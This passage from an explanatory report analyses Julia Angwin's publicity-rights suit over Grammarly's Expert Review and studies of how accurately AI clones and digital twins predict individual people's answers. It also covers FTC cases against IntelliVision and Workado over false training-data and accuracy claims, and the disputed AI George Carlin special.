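Angwin's suit doesn't require a court to decide any of this. It relies mainly on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their name and identity. Schneider, in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, contrasts this with copyright. A copyright case turns on whether a company copied someone's creative work, and a publicity case on whether it used someone's identity for commercial purposes without consent. Romer-Friedman and Berman plead four claims:

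- **California common law.** Superhuman used Angwin's identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and injured her by doing so.
- **California Civil Code section 3344.** It knowingly used her name in a product, or to advertise or sell one, without her prior consent.
- **New York Civil Rights Law sections 50 and 51.** It used a living person's name in New York for advertising or trade without her written consent. She can seek an order to stop the use as well as damages, and a jury may add exemplary damages if the use was knowing.
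- **Unjust enrichment.** As an alternative to the other three, Superhuman profited at her expense, and it would be unfair for it to keep the money.

Angwin lives in New York, but her lawyers invoke California law because they allege that Superhuman built the tool and ran it from its California headquarters. That lets them propose one class for everyone in the United States whose name the company used without consent, with a subclass of New York residents. They estimate that the class has at least hundreds of members.

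The dispute is over consent, and none of these claims requires deception, so Angwin could win even if every customer had known that she had nothing to do with the comments. A disclaimer is therefore a weak defence. It may even help her, since a company that denies any affiliation with the people it names comes close to admitting that it had no permission. Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years-long loathing of Grammarly* treats the disclaimer as a sign that the company suspected a legal problem. That inference is weaker, because companies routinely add such notices.

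The complaint does cite customers' beliefs as a source of harm to Angwin. Her lawyers allege that Superhuman designed the tool so that customers would think the experts were making the comments, or were at least associated with them. They give the example of a student who follows the advice, gets a bad grade and blames Angwin.

The suit is in federal court although it makes only state-law claims. Federal courts may hear such claims when the parties are citizens of different states (diversity jurisdiction). Angwin is a citizen of New York and Superhuman of California, and her lawyers say the amount in dispute exceeds the $5 million threshold for a class action of this kind. The class contains only people whose names Superhuman used, so a customer who paid for Expert Review believing that Angwin stood behind it would receive nothing if she won.

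State laws also protect people unevenly. In the *New York Times* essay quoted by FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), Angwin points out that publicity law covers only advertising in some states and all commercial uses in others, and that some states protect only celebrities. She wants a federal right, but thinks the No Fakes Act, a Senate bill against unauthorised AI replicas of people, is too narrow.

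The dead have even weaker legal claims. The New York provision that Angwin relies on covers "any living person", so it can't be used by the estate of bell hooks or of Carl Sagan, whose name Grammarly used on its help page. New York has separately added protection against digital replicas of dead people, but a name above a paragraph of editing advice probably doesn't count as a replica.

### What a deception claim would need in addition

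The FTC could bring a case on behalf of Superhuman's customers. Customers who sued under state consumer law would generally need to show that a statement was misleading, that it mattered to buyers and that they themselves suffered a loss.

The difficult part for subscribers would be proving a loss. Expert Review was one of about a dozen tools in the paid version of Grammarly, so most of them probably subscribed for something else. Mehrotra's remarks that the feature was "buried" and little used would help the company, since a customer who never noticed the experts can't have paid for them. Someone who subscribed specifically to get Stephen King's comments would have a much better claim, though perhaps only to a few months' fees.

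The company's records might supply some of the evidence. Mehrotra told The Verge that Superhuman had logged all interactions with the feature. If the logs include clicks, they would show how many customers opened a comment and reached the words "inspired by", and how many saw only a name next to their text.

A false-endorsement claim under the Lanham Act would protect the people named rather than the customers. Angwin would have to show not only that she hadn't consented but also that customers were likely to think she had approved the tool, and the court would have to weigh the disclaimer. Surveys or revealing internal messages could help her. A dead author's estate could make a similar argument, as the Clemente family did over the licence plates, because customers might think that hooks's heirs had licensed her name.

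Angwin could have added such a claim. The plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025), a case in the same court about AI copies of two voice actors, pleaded publicity, consumer-protection and Lanham Act claims together. Angwin may have left it out because her case is a class action. Whether Superhuman obtained consent is much the same question for everyone on its list, but whether customers were confused could depend on whether the person was King or an academic few of them had heard of.

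### Attribution or use of a name

Superhuman says in its defence that it credited people for their work. Alex Gay, a company vice-president, told The Verge that the experts appeared because their published works were "publicly available and widely cited". The company told Newton in a statement that the tool was meant to help users discover influential perspectives and scholarship. Mehrotra gave the fullest defence in his interview with Patel, arguing that people who publish online hope others will use their work and credit them, and that nobody can credit a writer without using the writer's name. He said each suggestion cited a particular work and linked to it, which he regards as attribution and quite different from impersonation.

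He also warned that journalism would be impossible if the law treated every attribution as a use of someone's name and likeness. Patel had discussed him on a podcast without asking first, he said, and under such a rule would have needed permission.

This is a reasonable worry, and the law does leave room for naming people. In trademark law, nominative fair use allows a business to use another's name to refer to that person or product, so long as it doesn't imply a connection. On Language Log, Brewer says he thinks a company could lawfully sell a service that edits documents according to the rules in Strunk and White's well-known American style manual, and could mention the two men when describing it, if it worded the description carefully.

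But a customer of that service could open the manual and find the rule. Patel objects that his work contains no such rule. "You just made something up and put my name on it," he told Mehrotra. Mehrotra replied that a podcast host may read someone's work and say what he takes from it, and may get it wrong. Patel answered that a host who does this presents the idea as his own. This seems to be their main disagreement. A comment headed "Grammarly's suggestion, after reading Julia Angwin" would have made the company responsible for the inference. Expert Review instead put the comment under Angwin's name and showed the explanation only to customers who clicked.

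The defence also addresses impersonation, which Angwin didn't allege. Patel pointed out that Angwin's suit concerns the commercial use of names without consent. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* makes a similar criticism of the interview, in which Patel asked three times how much the company should pay him to use his name and Mehrotra talked about attribution. The public availability of an author's work may affect whether a company can use the text, but it doesn't settle whether the company can sell a service under the author's name.

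Mehrotra's comparison with ordinary chatbots is stronger. Newton concedes that any chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks, without his permission or a disclaimer in fine print. He still considers Expert Review worse because Grammarly turned that ability into a product and charged for it, though he finds the distinction narrower than he would like. A further difference matters at least for deception, because someone who types Newton's name into a chatbot knows they have requested an imitation, whereas Grammarly's customers asked for a review and the tool supplied the names.

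### How courts have treated similar claims

Courts have so far let some publicity claims against AI products go past the first stage. In *Young v. NeoCortext*, Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued the maker of the face-swapping app Reface. He alleged that the company had exploited his likeness in violation of section 3344, the California statute that Angwin also invokes. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that Judge Wesley Hsu refused to dismiss the case in September 2023. He held that federal copyright law did not displace the claim. He also considered a First Amendment defence, which under California law protects a use that significantly transforms the person's likeness, but it did not end the case.

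Superhuman could try both arguments. The first looks weak, because Angwin complains about the use of her name, not about copying from her articles. For the second, the company could correctly say that the model produced new text instead of repeating hers. But the tool displayed her name and a biography without transforming either, and she objects to having the new text under her name.

The *Lovo* decision is closer to Angwin's New York claim because it comes from the same court and concerns the same statute. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) reports that the voice company argued mainly that New York's newer protection for digital replicas of the dead left living people outside the statute. The judge disagreed and let the publicity claims proceed. He dismissed copyright claims over the AI voices, which imitated the actors' recordings without reproducing them. Angwin's case is similar,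 since Grammarly can profit from her identity through a comment that doesn't contain a sentence she wrote. Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, when a judge asks only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so neither shows that Angwin will win.

The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. They accuse it of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. A court may have to decide how far a musician's identity extends beyond a name, and when a generated song uses it. Angwin can more easily show that Grammarly used her identity, because it displayed her name beside the advice.

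## Models built from one person's words: do they say what the person would say?

Julia Angwin never agreed to appear in Grammarly's Expert Review, and the advice under her name apparently came from a general-purpose model. Other developers build models from one person's writing, interviews or survey answers, usually with that person's consent. If Dr Lee signs a contract and hands over her papers and notes, a company can truthfully say that its app uses her work and that she approves of it. Users may still assume that the app answers as Lee would, which a contract can't guarantee. Three experiments provide evidence about that assumption, one with a well-known philosopher and two with members of the public.

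### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's responses to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants who knew Dennett's work or followed philosophy then tried to pick his answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

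The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had expected 80 per cent. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48 per cent. Another 98 ordinary research participants, who had to tell the model's responses from those of "an actual human philosopher", did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

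This is an impressive result for a model of that age, but the experts picked the average machine answer only about 12 per cent of the time. They were wrong 49 per cent of the time, and those errors were split among four machine answers. Chatbot users have a harder task, because they see one answer and have nothing by Dennett to compare it with.

The experiment also tested whether people could tell Dennett's answers from the model's, not whether he would have agreed with the model. A response can use Dennett's vocabulary and his kind of thought experiment while defending a view he rejected, or state his view correctly in prose too clumsy to pass as his. A test of agreement would need Dennett to mark which responses he accepted, which has been impossible since he died in 2024. Today's models write far better than GPT-3 and would probably be harder to spot, but that would be little evidence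 that he would have agreed with them.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, directly measured agreement between model and person. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test and took part in several experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

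The researchers didn't train a separate model for each person. They put the whole interview transcript into the prompt of an existing model, GPT-4o, and told it to imitate the participant. They called the result an agent. On average, an agent chose the same survey answer as its participant 68.85 per cent of the time, and participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. The headline measure, normalised accuracy, is the ratio of the two:

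normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matched ÷ share of answers the person repeated

68.85% ÷ 81.25% = 0.85

The score is divided because people are inconsistent. If someone gives one answer in June and another in July, it seems unfair to expect a model to do better. But the ratio is easy to misread, and a headline in The Decoder, *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy*, presented it as an ordinary success rate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that it isn't one. Out of 177 questions, a typical participant repeated about 144 answers, while the agent matched about 122 and got the other 55 wrong.

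Random guessing would score a normalised accuracy of 0.33, because the questions had 3.7 possible answers on average and guessing would match 27 per cent of the participant's answers. Agents that received only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or roughly 102 answers out of 177. Agents built from the two-hour interview matched about 20 more.

The normalised score can also exceed 1.0. Suppose a person has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. If asked twice, they will give the same answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always gave the person's settled view would match their first answer 90 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 ÷ 0.82, or 1.10. A score of 0.85 may therefore fall short of the best achievable score by more than 0.15.

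In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study, retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and replaced GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. With the interviews alone, raw accuracy was 69.4 per cent, barely higher than before, although the researchers had also removed 27 questions that resembled the interview too closely. Adding the participants' answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three points.

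The revision also tested whether these simulations were individual or generic. For 200 participants, it compared the simulation built from both interview and survey with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no information about anybody. The personal simulation agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the three experiments that a model can pick up something particular to a person.

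In games played for real money, the richest simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed participants' choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice would have missed by 0.28. When participants played a second time, their own choices differed from their first by 0.21. The interviews may have recorded people's beliefs about their own generosity more accurately than how generous they are with ten dollars.

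Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The Columbia twins

Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 Americans and released them as the dataset Twin-2K-500. A model given one person's answers is that person's "digital twin". According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is about 87.7 per cent of the figure for people answering the same questions a second time. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

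Those numbers look much like Park's. The group then gave the twins a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as their human counterparts.

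The researchers measured accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 1 - 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers also calculated a correlation across participants for each outcome, which is high if people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

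| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 was only 0.014 higher than that of a model given no information about the person, and the difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra information improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.197 squared). Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

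The twins were also too similar to one another. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than the real people's did. A full twin's answer was also closer to that of the model with no personal information than to that of the person it represented (0.175 away versus 0.252, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Switching models did not solve this. The researchers tried several, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, but none beat GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232.

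### Why the results differ

Park's results and Peng's differ partly because the two groups calculated correlations differently. Park's group correlated answers across questions for each person, while Peng's correlated them across people for each question. An invented example shows the effect. Ann and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model gives the same generic answers for both.

| | Family is important | Taxes are too high | Astrology is reliable |
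|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The model's answers for either | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Across the three statements, the model's answers have a correlation of 0.99 with Ann's and 0.94 with Ben's, because nearly everyone rates family above astrology. But the model would get no credit under Peng's method, because it doesn't distinguish Ann from Ben. For example, it doesn't predict that Ben will object more than Ann on taxes.

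This can't be the whole explanation, since Park's interviews did help with exact survey answers. The questions probably matter more. The General Social Survey covers religion, work and politics, as did many parts of the interview. In the 2026 revision, Park's group estimated that an interview contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng's participants answered questions about new material that their earlier answers may have barely covered. The choice of model seems less important, because Park's interview results changed little between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5.

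Familiar questions can also make a model look more accurate than it is because its training data may include earlier results on them. Peng's twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that may well have been described in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in opinion polling in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Their simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a subject with a great deal of published polling, but were up to 12.8 points out on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote the report for Verasight, whose business is surveying real people and which therefore has a stake in the answer.

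Other studies predict how groups will answer, which doesn't require getting any particular person right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that estimates how answers to a survey question divide, and that was trained without interviews or individual records. On new questions from surveys of a familiar type, its error was 0.045, meaning that 4.5 per cent of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real split. Using the national figure for every group would have given an error of 0.056. The model's estimates could be useful to a pollster, but a model can predict that 60 per cent of a group will say yes without identifying which people will.

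A company selling a version of Dr Lee needs it to predict how Dr Lee would answer a new question, and neither a convincing style nor good average results across a group are evidence that it can. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), recent models estimated people's personality traits from what those people had written, and many gave estimates close to what they would have predicted for anybody. Their average error was low because most people are fairly near the average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

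Only the Dennett experiment involved an expert answering questions in his own field. Lee's clone might do better than the twins, because she has published her opinions on ankle injuries and the app can look them up. The clone might also do worse, because a free-form answer about an unusual patient can go wrong in more ways than a choice among four options.

### Experts who have licensed a clone

Several experts now offer such clones of themselves, sometimes for money. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a popular podcast about product management, made one called Lennybot with Delphi, a start-up that builds a chatbot from a person's content and instructions. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Sarah Kessler reports that Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day. When she called it for advice on an imaginary peanut brittle company, a voice much like Rachitsky's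 asked who her customers were. She said children, and it replied that she was really selling to their parents.

That is sensible advice, and Rachitsky might well have given it. But he had probably never thought about peanut brittle, and he can't have approved the answer first because the bot gave it during a live call. He could read the transcripts later, but reading a day's worth at five minutes each would take him more than eight hours.

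Rachitsky is open about what Lennybot is, and tells people who write to him to ask it instead. Delphi also trained a clone of the relationship coach Matthew Hussey on 17 years of his material. Hussey called it "Matthew AI" to manage expectations of what it could do, according to Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025). Users can tell from both names that they are talking to software, but not whether a given answer repeats something the expert has said or is the model's guess.

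The closest product to the Lee app may be Onix, which was in early access in August 2026 and is starting with health and wellness. The Media Copilot's *Who owns your expertise in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that Onix combines an expert's published work with private notes and unpublished manuscripts. Onix's chief executive, David Bennahum, calls the result an "authorized version" of the expert, as opposed to the "bootleg" version that a general-purpose chatbot assembles from the internet.

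The contrast is fair, since a licensed clone gives an expert a say and an income, and a general-purpose chatbot's imitation of her gives her neither. She can also supply the clone with material that no other model has. Park's results suggest that more material of the right kind helps, if only by a few points.

Clones also reach people who otherwise couldn't consult the expert. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach who has worked with Google and Pfizer, offers hers to prospective clients who can't afford her fee. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail advisory firm, charges US$30 a month for a chatbot that discusses some of the research he normally provides to large companies. These customers' alternative is a book or podcast, which can't respond to the details of their situation.

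The main objection is that a clone attributes new statements to someone who has never considered the question. Delphi's chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, told Kessler that a digital mind is a new kind of artefact, like a book or a painting. But an author can read her whole book before it comes out and remove what she doesn't believe, which she can't do with answers a clone hasn't yet given. Permission determines whether the company may use Lee's name, but with or without it, the clone's answers are only predictions of what she thinks.

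Pew Research Center, which conducts opinion polls, takes a similar position on simulated respondents. It accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but considers asking real people a core part of what polling is for. A patient who wants a second opinion from Lee could reasonably feel the same way. Some users do care about the difference. Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, had limited office hours, so he offered students meetings with his AI double, but they wanted to meet him instead.

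Another objection follows from the Columbia results. People usually pay for a particular expert because she sees something that others miss. If a clone of Lee drifts towards the generic answer, as the twins did, it will agree with her on ordinary questions, as a free chatbot would, but it will be least reliable on the questions where she disagrees with other doctors.

Sellers and investors sometimes promise more than a good imitation. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which led a US$16 million investment in Delphi, writes in *Delphi's Dara Ladjevardian* that the company's technology "captures how people think and reason". If an advertiser made that claim to customers in the United States, the FTC would expect it to have evidence before making it. None of the three experiments would be enough, because they tested other systems and mostly other kinds of question.

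The company behind the Lee app could get suitable evidence fairly cheaply. It could write 100 questions that Lee has never answered in public, have her answer them, and ask her again some weeks later. It would also put the questions to the clone and to the underlying model without any of her material. Doctors who didn't know the source of each answer would then judge which ones gave the same advice as Lee's first answers.

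Suppose Lee's second answers agreed with her first 90 times, the clone agreed 78 times and the plain model 74 times. Lee's material would have added only four matching answers, a quarter of the 16 that separated the plain model from Lee herself, but the company could still report a high normalised accuracy of 0.87 (78 ÷ 90). The claim "Answers like Dr Lee" would be generous. If the plain model had agreed only 40 times, the clone would have closed about three quarters of the gap, and the claim would have much better support.

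The company could also tell users where each answer came from. Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words* advertises a small service of this kind that labels every reply "Known", "Inferred" or "Unknown". "Known" means the content comes from something the person said, and "Inferred" means it is a guess from their views. The labels are useful only if they are right, and a model that wrongly attributes an opinion to Lee could also label it "Known". Still, they show the user the distinction with each answer, whereas Lennybot's caller heard a familiar voice with no such labels.

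The company could draft replies to patients' 200 most common questions, and Lee could correct and sign them. The app could then show those replies word for word as hers and answer everything else under a notice such as "Generated from Dr Lee's writing. She has not seen this answer."

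## False statements about training data: IntelliVision, Workado and the George Carlin special

The notice suggested for the Lee app, "Generated from Dr Lee's writing", helps patients only if it is true, and they cannot see what the company gave its model. A training claim is a statement about the data a model learned from, and buyers usually have to take it on trust. The FTC has alleged that two companies made training claims that were badly wrong, one selling facial recognition software and the other a tool for detecting AI-written text. Both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge has ruled on whether they are true.

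### IntelliVision's "millions of faces"

IntelliVision Technologies sells facial recognition software to manufacturers, one of which built it into a home security system that residents can open by scanning their faces. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company quotes its website as promising "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The faces supposedly came from datasets around the world. According to the FTC, IntelliVision had images of about 100,000 different people and used software to make multiple variants of those images.

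The FTC didn't say how many variants there were. If IntelliVision started with one picture per person, it would have needed 20 versions of each, counting the original, to reach even two million.

Buyers care about the size of the training set because they infer performance from it, and the word "through" on the website implied that link. A face recognition model has to learn to tell differences between people from differences in lighting or angle. Variants of a photograph can help with lighting and angle, but they can't show the model what anyone else looks like. If 2 per cent of the original 100,000 people were East African women, making 20 versions of every picture would leave that share at 2 per cent and add no new women to the group. A manufacturer that read about millions of faces from around the world would expect the training set to include many more East African women than it did.

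The FTC also had evidence about performance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests face recognition algorithms and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, IntelliVision was not among the best 100 on one measure, how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. These results contradict the company's claims about accuracy and bias, but they don't show how many faces it trained on, because a company with millions of real faces could have done just as badly.

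### Whether a computer-made variant counts as a face

The FTC called the training claim "false or misleading" and didn't have to say which, because section 5 of the FTC Act covers both. The difference would matter to a competitor suing under the Lanham Act, who wouldn't need a consumer survey to show that people were misled if the claim was literally false.

IntelliVision's best argument would be that engineers count training examples, and each variant of an image counts as a separate example. Altering images to get more examples is a standard technique called data augmentation. By that count, "trained on millions of images" could be literally true. IntelliVision used that phrase elsewhere on its website, and the FTC quoted it but challenged only the claim about faces.

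"Faces" is harder to defend than "images". Most readers would count twenty photographs of one woman as twenty images of one face. Variants made on a computer in California also don't come from "around the world". The claim about faces therefore looks false in its ordinary meaning, while the claim about images looks misleading and would also be false if the total never reached the millions even with the variants included.

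A claim of "millions of faces" would be less clearly misleading if the images showed entirely synthetic people. A million such portraits would be a million faces in one sense, and they might improve the product. But the software that generated them learned from a limited number of real people, so a buyer who heard only "millions of faces" would still overestimate how much of humanity the training data covered. IntelliVision could have told its customers what they needed to know by saying "trained on images of 100,000 people and computer-generated variations of them."

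### Workado's AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that highlighted sentences in red, orange or green according to how likely they were to be AI-written. The company aimed the tool mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use from September 2023 to August 2024. Its website said the tool was "Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more" and was 98.3 per cent accurate, including on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

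The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado took a free model from the internet and did not build, train or adjust it itself. Two Norwegian undergraduates, Sivesind and Winje, had developed the model for *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, a thesis project on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On other abstracts it was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and the FTC alleges that Workado took its accuracy figure from tests of this kind.

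The students' best accuracy result on non-academic text was 74.5 per cent, and the model caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts. In its press release, the FTC gave 53 per cent as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, but that figure leaves out the human-written texts. Suppose both numbers come from a single test of 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written. The model would have judged 745 correctly, including 266 of the 500 AI texts and 479 of the 500 human ones. It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only 21 of the human ones.

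Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That description is fair for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be caught, but too harsh for a teacher worried about accusing an innocent student. For both users, accuracy was well below the claimed 98 per cent.

The students' other detectors show why training data should matter to a buyer. Sivesind and Winje also trained models on introductions to Wikipedia articles, and on a mixture of introductions and abstracts. They scored the mixed models on F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flagged texts that are AI-written. The best mixed model scored 0.997 on Wikipedia text but only 0.829 on abstracts, although it was trained on both. A detector can do much better on one kind of writing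 than on another, so a blogger has good reason to prefer one trained on blogs. Workado could have made the Wikipedia part of its claim true by picking a different free model from the same project, but none of those models was trained on blog posts.

The FTC nevertheless charged only the 98 per cent claim, and used the training data to explain why that figure had no support. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reported that the FTC had called the training claims false too. The alleged facts do contradict those claims, but unlike in the IntelliVision case, the FTC did not charge them as a separate violation.

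### Substantiation and puffery

An advertiser that states a fact also implies that it has a reasonable basis for stating it. If it has none, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive without proving the statement false. How much evidence the advertiser needs depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is wrong, the cost of checking it and what experts in the field would consider reasonable.

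The evidence for an accuracy claim is normally a test under conditions like those in which customers will use the product. Workado had a test, but it used the wrong kind of text. The natural evidence for a claim about training data is a record of what went into the model, such as a list of files. Workado could have found out what its detector was trained on by reading the students' public description.

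The company behind the Lee app has no such record if it rents a general-purpose model. The model probably learned from some of Dr Lee's papers, but the company would be advertising a guess as a fact, which can break the rule even if the claim is true.

In a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, explained how the requirement applies to ambiguous words. He wrote that people disagree about what makes software biased, and that he didn't want the FTC to pick a definition. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so it had to bear "the burden of substantiating all reasonable interpretations". One such interpretation was equal error rates across race and sex, which its software didn't have.

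"Trained on" is also ambiguous. In a model's technical documentation it may mean only that some text was in the dataset, but on the front page of an app it can suggest that the text affects the answers. By Ferguson's reasoning, a company that doesn't specify which meaning it intends needs evidence for both.

Advertisers don't have to substantiate puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take it as fact, like "the best coffee in town". Workado's advertisements described its detector as "one of the most trusted", and the FTC quoted the phrase but did not challenge it. IntelliVision's claim to one of the highest accuracy rates on the market sounds similar, but it could be checked against a ranking that NIST publishes, and the FTC challenged it.

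Claims about training are mostly factual claims rather than puffery. Workado said on its website that the detector had learned from "a vast amount of material", and a court might well treat "vast" as puffery, even when it describes 20,000 abstracts. "Wikipedia entries" is a factual claim about what a file contains. For the Lee app, "steeped in the wisdom of great physicians" would probably count as puffery, but "trained on Dr Lee's 40 papers" would be a factual claim.

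### What the two orders require

IntelliVision's order became final on 8 January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, and lasts 20 years. The FTC approved it 5–0 after receiving no public comments. IntelliVision may not misrepresent the accuracy of its software, how it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it resists being fooled by photographs, and it must have reliable tests to support any claims about these. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also requires the company to record the number of images in each test and the number of different people in them. Its advertising had blurred that distinction, but the requirement covers test data, not training data.

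Workado's order became final on 21 August 2025, by a vote of 3–0, and also lasts 20 years. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company needs competent and reliable evidence for every claim about how well a detector works. It must keep records of any steps it took to prevent overlap between training and test data, and of why the test data suit the product's expected uses. Anyone who had tried to write that second explanation in 2023 would have noticed that marketing copy differs from research abstracts. The evidence must also be timely, and a test on text from 2023 would soon be out of date. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* takes the order to mean that Workado must repeat its tests whenever it repeats a claim, which is slightly more than the order requires.

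Workado paid no money, but it had to email its subscribers a letter, drafted by the FTC, stating that the company had claimed 98 per cent accuracy and that the FTC found no proof. The letter does not mention the training data, so a subscriber who had chosen the detector because it was supposedly trained on Wikipedia and the blog posts would not learn from the letter that the model was trained on neither.

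Neither order expressly forbids false statements about training data. A false claim that software was "trained on millions of faces" would probably still violate IntelliVision's order, because it implies something about accuracy. A false training claim that implied nothing about accuracy would fall under section 5 alone. Each breach of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088, whereas a first violation of section 5 usually carries no fine.

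The public can't inspect Workado's evidence either. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement that the company post a statement of the evidence on its web pages. The order contains no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims enough.

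### The AI that had studied George Carlin

In January 2024 the comedy podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special, *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, in a voice like that of the American comedian, who had died in 2008. The hosts, Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, presented Dudesy as an AI that helped run their show. In the introduction, the Dudesy voice told listeners they would hear an impersonation, not Carlin himself, and claimed to have listened to all of his material.

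Carlin's estate sued the makers in federal court in California later that month, alleging that they had infringed its copyrights by copying decades of his routines to train an AI. It also relied on the right of publicity, which in California lasts 70 years after death. Sasso's spokesperson, Danielle Del, then told reporters that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special.

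If Del was right, the training claim was false in an unusual way, because the makers had advertised Kultgen's work as an AI's. The disclaimer at the start would have been accurate about Carlin's absence but wrong about who wrote the special. People who took it as evidence of what AI could do with a comedian's life's work would have been judging Kultgen's writing instead.

Saying that a model had been trained on Carlin's routines also exposed the makers to a copyright claim they might otherwise have avoided. If nobody trained a model, there was no training that could have infringed copyright. The right-of-publicity claim didn't depend on training, because the special used Carlin's name and imitated his voice regardless of who wrote the jokes. Del's statement addressed the writing but not whether software had produced the voice.

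The parties settled in April 2024, so no court decided how the makers had produced the special. They agreed to take it down permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. Both of the makers' accounts had suited them at the time. An AI comedian attracted an audience in January, and after the estate sued, a human author was a better answer to the copyright claim.

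### The FTC's later course

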